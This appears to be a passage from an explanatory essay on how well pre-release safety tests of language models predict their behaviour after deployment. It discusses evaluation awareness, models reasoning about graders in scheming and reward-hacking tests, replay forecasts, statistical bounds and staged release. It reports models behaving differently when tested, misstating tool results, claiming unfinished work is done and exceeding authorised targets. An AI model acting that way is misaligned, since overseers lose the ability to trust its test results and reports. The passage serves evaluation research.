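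Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in the tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would protect real users. According to thezvi, the suppression reduced the model's statements about being tested more than its unstated recognition of tests, so the experiment may understate the effect. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

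This is probably the best evidence that current models behave mostly the same in tests and in real use. It is less reassuring because the acceptable failure rate is so low. An increase from 0.1% to 0.2% might look small in an experiment, but it would add 1,000 unauthorised actions over the assistant's million tasks.

Other evidence suggests larger effects in tests built to tempt a model. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues used a monitor to look for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the model. They found it in 62% of GPT-5.2's transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% of those from tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring), but in only 0.12% of production transcripts. The monitor also rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions,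 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 50 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward hacking tests. However, these results all depend on a monitor's judgments of written reasoning, and nobody reran the same tasks without the cues that suggested a test.

### Failure rates before and after release

Comparing failure rates matters most for the bounds, because two distributions can be far apart and still produce the same rate. Williams and colleagues report figures for four releases in the GPT-5 series.

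OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. On these, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time, about 1,200 times its rate in production. Inflated test rates would be harmless if they rose and fell with production rates, but they often didn't. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% in the tests but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies in production. For extremist content, all four models had perfect test scores, but each produced some after release.

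Replaying earlier conversations through the new model gave much better forecasts. The table shows six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. They fixed the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
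| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misstating the results of tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

The largest absolute gap across the 20 categories is about 0.2 percentage points, far smaller than a total variation distance of 0.94. Relative errors matter more when failures are rare. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the series. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, five of them by more than a factor of two. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered 19 categories, but covering the remaining one, the calculator trick, would have taken a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute that underestimate mainly to unfaithful replay,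 not to a change in what users asked.

They also compared replay with simply assuming that each rate would be the same as the previous model's. Replay had a lower error in 11 of 20 categories, and the planned statistical test showed no overall advantage. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay had a lower error in eight of those. Labs most need to forecast these larger changes.

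A factor of four is therefore a plausible allowance for common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat. It is not a limit on the density ratio, because such a limit would have to hold for every possible failure region, including ones that nobody tracks. For example, the assistant might take an unauthorised action that depends on a tool or permission that appears in no earlier conversation.

### What developers say about their tests

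In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports error rates on prompts built from cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In a separate test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for Astra and 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards.

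That is a real-world counterpart to the assistant's test run without failures. The upper bound it supports on the failure rate depends on the number of independent cases, and would be 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. Either bound would apply only to tasks like those in the test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

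Other developers check whether their tests are representative of deployment by counting how often a model says that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports roughly the same rate in safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in the tests of resistance to jailbreaks. It adds that a model's failure to mention testing is no evidence that the model is unaware of it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested would have made the results unreliable.

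Williams and colleagues state a numerical bound on one part of deployment risk. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They conclude with 95% confidence that no new kind occurs in more than 0.003% of conversations. They assume that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and it would appear fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%. By a union bound, the probability of missing at least one of ten such kinds is at most 5%.

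This bound needs no assumption about how deployment differs from the tests, because the sample comes from deployment. But it was available only after release, and it covers two weeks of ChatGPT conversations, excluding business users, coding agents and attached files. It also applies to each new kind of failure separately, so ten kinds just below the threshold could together account for almost 290 failures per million replies.

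### What each remedy reduces

More realistic tests reduce both the total variation distance between tests and deployment and the density ratio. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. This gap implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.003. The true distance could be larger, partly because GPT-5.2 was looking for tests in general rather than signs of replay.

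Williams and colleagues ran a harder check for coding agents, in which a GPT-5.4 judge saw two endings to the same session, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the simulator gained access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls. The limit on the AUC also applies to these choices, so the minimum distance fell from 0.52 to 0.005. The check can't detect a change in what users ask for, because both endings followed the same beginning.

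Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's recent traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Doing so gave an average error of a factor of 2.4 for ChatGPT, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

Evaluators can remove only some of the signs that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates signs in the environment, such as an artificial file system, from signs in the task. Better engineering can remove the signs in the environment. Those in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that UK AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test whenever it received such a task. In terms of the bounds, these tasks are a part of the future deployment distribution that nobody can sample from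 yet.

A lab can also train the model to ignore signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, penalised models during training when a probe could tell from their internal activations whether they were in a test. This reduced three kinds of built-in failure, including writing insecure code in response to a trigger, without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the failures stopped even though the probe could still tell, and in others they stopped and then returned as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't.

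This remedy reduces the system's response to the distance between test and deployment inputs but leaves the distance itself unchanged. Even if it worked completely, it would not bound the deployment risk. For example, an assistant that reads only the "approved" tag may be unable to distinguish a test from deployment, and it will still act on every copied tag after release.

Staged release replaces one large shift with several small ones. Suppose the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.01 at each of ten stages, and reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks at each stage without finding a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate at the next stage is then about 1.2%, with 95% confidence for all ten stages together. A single shift of 0.1 would give a bound of 10.1%. Early stages also involve fewer tasks, so a wrong assumption does less damage. But the lab still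 has to assume a limit on the shift at each stage. The last shift may be the largest, because attackers who find a weakness gain more by keeping it secret until the assistant has access to everyone's accounts.
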